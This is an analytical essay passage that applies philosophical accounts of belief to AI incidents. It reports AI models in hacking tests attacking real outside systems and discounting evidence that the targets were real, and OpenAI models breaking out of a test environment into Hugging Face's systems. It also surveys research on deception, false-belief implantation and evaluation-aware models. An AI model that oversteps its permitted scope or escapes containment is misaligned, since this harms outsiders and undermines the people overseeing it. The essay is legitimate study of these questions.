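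Mythos 5 is harder to judge. Its remark that a real attack would not be okay suggests that it mattered to the model whether the attack was real. But its grounds for thinking it was in a simulation were very weak, and that conclusion allowed it to carry on. People who want to keep going often find weak arguments for doing so convincing. One test would be to give the model equally weak evidence that a target is real, when accepting that evidence would mean giving up the task. If it accepted weak evidence only when this let it continue, its belief would depend on its goal, and "it made a mistake" would be an incomplete explanation. Anthropic says the model should not have gone as far as it did, whatever it believed.

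Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that nobody set up as an experiment. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' aims. It was arranging an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Anthropic points out that those models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open. A model that has to break through a barrier has less reason to think that what lies beyond it is part of the test. That false belief is therefore a less plausible explanation of what OpenAI's models did, although breaking out doesn't by itself show what their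 goal was.

### Acting as though one had seen it

AI researchers have a definition of belief that bears directly on such cases. Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), because they wanted to define deception, and deceiving someone involves giving them a false belief. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it, an agent believes a proposition if:

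1. it acts as though it observed that the proposition is true, and
2. it would act differently if it observed that the proposition is false.

If the agent would do the same thing in either case, its behaviour doesn't determine what it believes.

Suppose four agents are taking a hacking test, and each comes across a server that, unknown to them, belongs to an outsider. Each agent can attack the server or leave it alone.

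| Agent | If it saw that the server was in the test | If it saw that it was not | What it does, having seen neither | Does it believe the server is in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | attacks | leaves it | attacks | yes, falsely |
| Cautious | attacks | leaves it | leaves it | no, it believes the opposite |
| Indifferent | attacks | attacks | attacks | undetermined |
| Hostile | leaves it | attacks | attacks | no, it believes the opposite |

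Three of the agents attack the server, and the definition leads to a different conclusion about what each believes. The careful agent is mistaken about whose server it is. The hostile agent, which wants to harm outsiders, is right about this. The indifferent agent might be right, be mistaken, or have no belief about it.

The definition handles the circle of beliefs and desires that defeated simple behavioural definitions well. It compares what an agent does with what the same agent would do if it had seen the answer, so the agent's goals are included on both sides of the comparison. It therefore doesn't need to specify what someone who believes that a server is in the test will do. Stout identifies a person's goals in a similar way, by what that person would do when the facts are plain.

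But the definition has trouble with Opus 4.7, at least in the two runs where the model didn't decide that the company was part of the exercise. The model wrote that the system was real and attacked it anyway. If we count only the attack, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it believed the system was real. If we count what it wrote, it responded to the evidence and had a true belief. Price had the same trouble with his belief that Vladivostok is a large town, since nothing he did depended on it except what he would say about the place. How the definition applies in these cases therefore depends on whether writing in one's own reasoning counts as acting, which the two conditions don't settle.

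The definition also covers only agents that act as though they had seen the answer, and many agents will be unsure. An agent that thinks a server is probably in the test, but cares a lot about not harming outsiders, may stop at the same point as one that is fairly sure it has reached an outsider's server but cares much less. This is the same problem as with Anna and Bea, who took their umbrellas for different reasons.

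A practical difficulty is that telling an agent that a server is real does not necessarily make it *observe* this, since the agent may take the announcement to be part of the test. Ramsey's imaginary experimenter needed the powers of the Almighty for a similar reason. In two of its runs, Opus 4.7 had worked out for itself that the company was real, and still found a way to treat it as part of the exercise.

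### Acceptance, models and self-reports

Starace and colleagues have since applied the definition to algorithms in general. To avoid claiming that an algorithm has a mind, they speak of "acceptance", which they define as acting as though a proposition is true. An algorithm then deceives someone if it intentionally leads her to accept a falsehood that it doesn't itself act on. This standard is usable for regulating research, which is their aim, but it is a generous standard for belief, because a thermostat that turns on the heating acts as though the room were cold. Dennett would accept that the thermostat has a belief, but most people who ask whether Claude had a false belief mean something more by the word.

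On this account, an agent can't accept both a proposition and its negation. Geraldine says that her son doesn't smoke but behaves at night as though he does. If an AI agent's statements and behaviour conflicted in this way, we would have to describe it as accepting different things in different situations.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) mentions Ward's account but emphasises that a lie is an assertion the speaker *knows* to be false. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) more simply asks a model how likely its answer is to be correct and calls the reply the model's belief, though it warns that such a reply doesn't directly establish an internal state of belief.

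Ward himself makes a more substantial change. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings, in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables that influence it. The agent believes whatever its model makes most likely, given what it has observed. It is mistaken when this differs from how things are, which can happen in two ways.

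They illustrate both with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly tell him that a player is offside, he gives offside. Another thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, although they are honest and never make a mistake. When they correctly tell him that a goal was onside, he disallows it. Both referees honestly say what they think, and both are wrong. But nobody in the first referee's position could have done better, whereas the second had all the information he needed and a bad theory about where it came from.

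Anthropic's models started out like the first referee, because a source they had every reason to trust told them they had no internet access. By the end, Mythos 5 looks more like the second referee. It had good evidence that it was on the internet but dismissed it because of a bad theory about what date a real system would have. Ward's earlier definition can't distinguish these two kinds of error, because both agents act as though they had observed the same thing.

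The drawback of the change is that we can't see an agent's model of the world. Friedl and colleagues appeal to a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which says that an agent that chooses the best action however its surroundings change must have learned how those surroundings work. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given, and in Anthropic's incidents the goal is also in doubt.

### Any goal will fit

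Friedl and colleagues also show how training can leave an agent's goal undetermined. Suppose someone trains an agent to label computer code as correct or incorrect, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The agent may learn to say whether code is correct, or to say what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answers until the agent meets code that the engineer would mislabel. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not favour any one of several equally capable agents may produce an agent with either goal.

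The same reasoning applies to hacking tests. In a properly sealed test, every system a model can reach is part of the exercise. A model that attacks only systems in the exercise will therefore behave the same as one that attacks anything that might lead to the flag, however many sealed tests they take. Anthropic's misconfigured tests were among the few situations where the two models could behave differently, which makes the tests unusually informative as well as dangerous.

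Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They assume that we know an agent's policy, π, which is what it would do in every possible situation. We want to explain π by a goal, *R*, and a decision procedure, *d*, which turns a goal into a policy. The procedure includes the agent's beliefs and any flaws in its reasoning. The explanation fits if *d*(*R*) = π.

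Now take a goal, *R*\*, that gives the agent 1 point for doing whatever π does in its situation and 0 for doing anything else. Several explanations fit:

- The agent's goal is *R*\*, and it always does what is best for its goal.
- The agent's goal is the reverse of *R*\*, and it always does what is worst for its goal.
- The agent has some other goal, or none at all, and its procedure produces π whatever the goal is.

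If π includes attacking an outsider's server, the agent may have wanted to attack it, or it may have strongly wanted not to and been very bad at getting what it wanted. More observations won't tell us which, since we have assumed that we already know everything the agent would do, including in the columns of the table that separated the careful agent from the indifferent one. We could still say that the indifferent agent cares about outsiders, but its reasoning fails every time it discovers that it has reached one.

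Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't give us the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the goal and the procedure. We can turn a program for π into a program for any explanation in the list by adding a few fixed lines, such as "1 point for doing what π does". No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because we can work out π from any explanation. So these absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The true one, which separates what the agent wants from the mistakes it makes, contains information that the policy alone doesn't, and will probably be longer.

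They conclude that we need assumptions about goals or reasoning that we can't derive from any amount of behaviour. Davidson's principle of charity and Dennett's assumption of rationality are examples. Such assumptions may still be true, and we may have good reason to make them. We know a great deal about children, so we assume that Max wants his chocolate. We know much less about what training produces in an AI system.

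### Testing a belief without knowing the goal

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) have since given a partial answer, for cases where an agent tells us what it believes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, they found a way to test whether the agent acts on what it says, and the test doesn't assume that we know the agent's goal. They asked language models how likely a patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the models the same information and asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

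They restrict what the agent may want. An action's value can depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not directly on the *evidence* the agent received. Without this restriction, we could say, as with *R*\*, that the agent values doing whatever it does when it gets that evidence, and any behaviour would fit any belief. They also assume that the agent is roughly rational, meaning that it tends to choose better actions, but with some randomness.

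It follows that the agent's choices shouldn't reveal more about the patients than its stated probabilities do. Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses the illness in 50 patients, of whom 20 (40%) are ill, compared with 10 (20%) of the other 50. Its stated probabilities are accurate on average, but something in the model distinguishes the two groups, and those probabilities omit it. Whatever its goal, the model can't have been acting on a belief that each patient had a 30% chance of being ill.

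Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the models' choices contained information that their stated probabilities didn't. Taking the choices into account improved predictions of who was ill by 15% on average for Llama and by 5 or 6% for the other three, though for two of those three the improvement might be zero. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether higher stated probabilities led to choices better suited to a patient who was ill. The results clearly passed this second test in nine combinations and clearly failed it in one.

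So these models' reported beliefs are a fairly good but incomplete guide to what they act on. Yamin and colleagues say that even passing the tests would be closer to failing to refute a reported belief than to proving it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could still be misreporting on purpose. The tests also don't identify the agent's goal. If Mythos 5 had reported a 5% chance that its target was real, they could show, over many similar runs, whether it could have been acting on that figure, but not how much weight it would give to being wrong.

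Some aims may be easier to infer from behaviour than others. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) compares how well classifiers can infer agents' motivations and values from what the agents did. The classifiers extracted information about motivations roughly six times as efficiently as information about values, because agents with different values often did the same things.

### Training a model to believe something false

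Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about behaviour, so it doesn't apply in the same way to evidence from inside a system. Two systems with the same policy can work very differently, as Block's table of conversations shows. Researchers can also do experiments on a neural network that nobody could do on a person, because they can record every number in it and change any of them.

They still need to know which internal states to count as beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A state that represents what a model takes to be true should be:

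- accurate, so that it generally tracks what is true in areas the model knows about;
- coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true;
- uniform, so that it works in the same way for different subjects;
- used, so that it affects what the model does.

The conditions resemble Lewis's causal roles, except that accuracy depends on the world as well as the model. They also allow for error, since a state that is usually accurate can be wrong about a particular server. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested methods meant to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and found that a method that worked on simple statements could fail when "not" was added to them. Such a method has detected something that correlates with truth in one set of sentences, which is not enough to make it a belief.

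The last condition, use, matters most for explaining action. Yamin and colleagues describe their tests as a way to apply it from the outside.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tried to give models false beliefs and then tested how closely these resembled the models' ordinary ones. One technique is to train a model on many documents, written by another language model, that take a falsehood for granted. They tested whether the falsehood affected the model's answers to questions several steps removed from it, whether it survived when someone challenged the model or told it to check its own answer, and whether the model's internal activity represented it in the same way as things the model had learned normally. For example, a model that believed Sydney was the capital of Australia should also place the parliament there, and it should keep its answer when someone mentions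 Canberra.

Falsehoods taught by training on documents often passed these tests. Those stated in the instructions did not, and neither did those implanted by directly editing a small part of the network. But falsehoods that contradicted basic facts about the world remained fragile even after training on documents, and the model represented them differently from what it seemed to know. This is good evidence that repeating a falsehood and believing it are different states in a language model, and that the difference appears in both the model's inferences and its internal activity. It also suggests caution in interpreting Anthropic's incidents, because the models had learned only from their instructions that they were offline.

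In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues worked with the same belief that is at issue in the incidents. They trained a model to write Python code in a slightly different style when it was being tested, and taught it that a certain cue always meant a test. They then added a fixed pattern of numbers, derived from the model before this training, to its internal activity. With the pattern added, the model wrote code in its ordinary style even when the cue was present.

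A similar experiment might separate the two explanations of what Mythos 5 did. Researchers could weaken whatever in the model marks a situation as a test, put the model in a sealed copy of the same environment, and see whether it stopped. If it stopped, we would have good reason to say that it had originally continued because it believed its target was simulated. If it continued, indifference would look more likely. This change might also make the model more cautious in general, so the researchers would need to check that it still attacked targets it had clear permission to attack.

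### Who has the belief

All this assumes that a language model can have beliefs. *Truthful AI* (2021) left it unclear whether systems like GPT-3 had any, and suggested that attributing beliefs to later systems would be useful if it helped predict their behaviour. Those later systems now exist, and philosophers disagree about whether they have beliefs.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that, according to nearly every theory of belief they consider, some existing systems have beliefs. Their main example is a group of agents in a simulated town. Each agent consists of a language model and a file where it records its observations and plans. One agent, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting the others and asking what they would like to do, then planned the party around their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini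 suggest that, for such an agent, believing something means having a sentence in its file that expresses it and affects what the agent says, does and concludes. They think the agent satisfies Marcus's definition, and Davidson's and Dennett's too, because its many conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. On Schwitzgebel's account, an agent with no conscious experience would be a borderline case.

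Mythos 5's reasoning fits this description quite well. The model wrote that it was in a simulation and interpreted later events in that light. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a more general test based on Dennett's intentional stance. The test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. List doesn't claim that any current system passes.

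In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argued against attributing beliefs to language models. He said that a language model fundamentally only predicts which words are likely to come next, and so isn't judging whether anything is true. This is persuasive about a model that merely continues a text, but less so about one that tries something on a server, gets an unexpected reply and changes its plan.

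In the most recent sceptical argument, which doesn't depend on prediction, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a machine that tosses two coins. One decides whether it says that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it says that it will admit this. A quarter of the time it says that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, although nothing in the machine connects the two statements. Shkolnikov also points out, in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, that a model later asked what it was thinking may make up its answer at that point. If we tell a model to choose a secret number and ask for it several turns later, its answer doesn't show that it had chosen one.

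This is a good reason not to rely on asking Claude afterwards why it attacked. But Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning before it acted, and Shkolnikov himself says that the text a model has already produced influences what it produces next. We could test whether a particular sentence made a difference by changing it and running the model again from that point. Shkolnikov accepts evidence of this kind. In experiments with two families of models, changing what the recipient of a message knew sometimes changed how strongly the model favoured a deceptive answer.

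Shkolnikov also objects that even then, the deception may not be the model's own. If the instructions give a character a goal and the model works out what that character would do, the goal belongs to the character. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions set the goal of finding the flag, and in at least one test Claude was playing an employee of an invented company. Anthropic likewise says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

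This objection applies better to goals than to beliefs. An actor playing Othello doesn't believe that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and his desire for revenge comes from the script. But if he mistakes a real knife for a prop and stabs a colleague with it, the mistake is his own, even though the stabbing was in the script. Mythos 5's instructions were to attack, and they included the claim that it was offline, but not the claim that the date proved this. Shkolnikov could answer that the model learned to reason this way from stories about simulated worlds. That may be true, but it would only explain where the mistake came from, and the mistake would still be the model's own.
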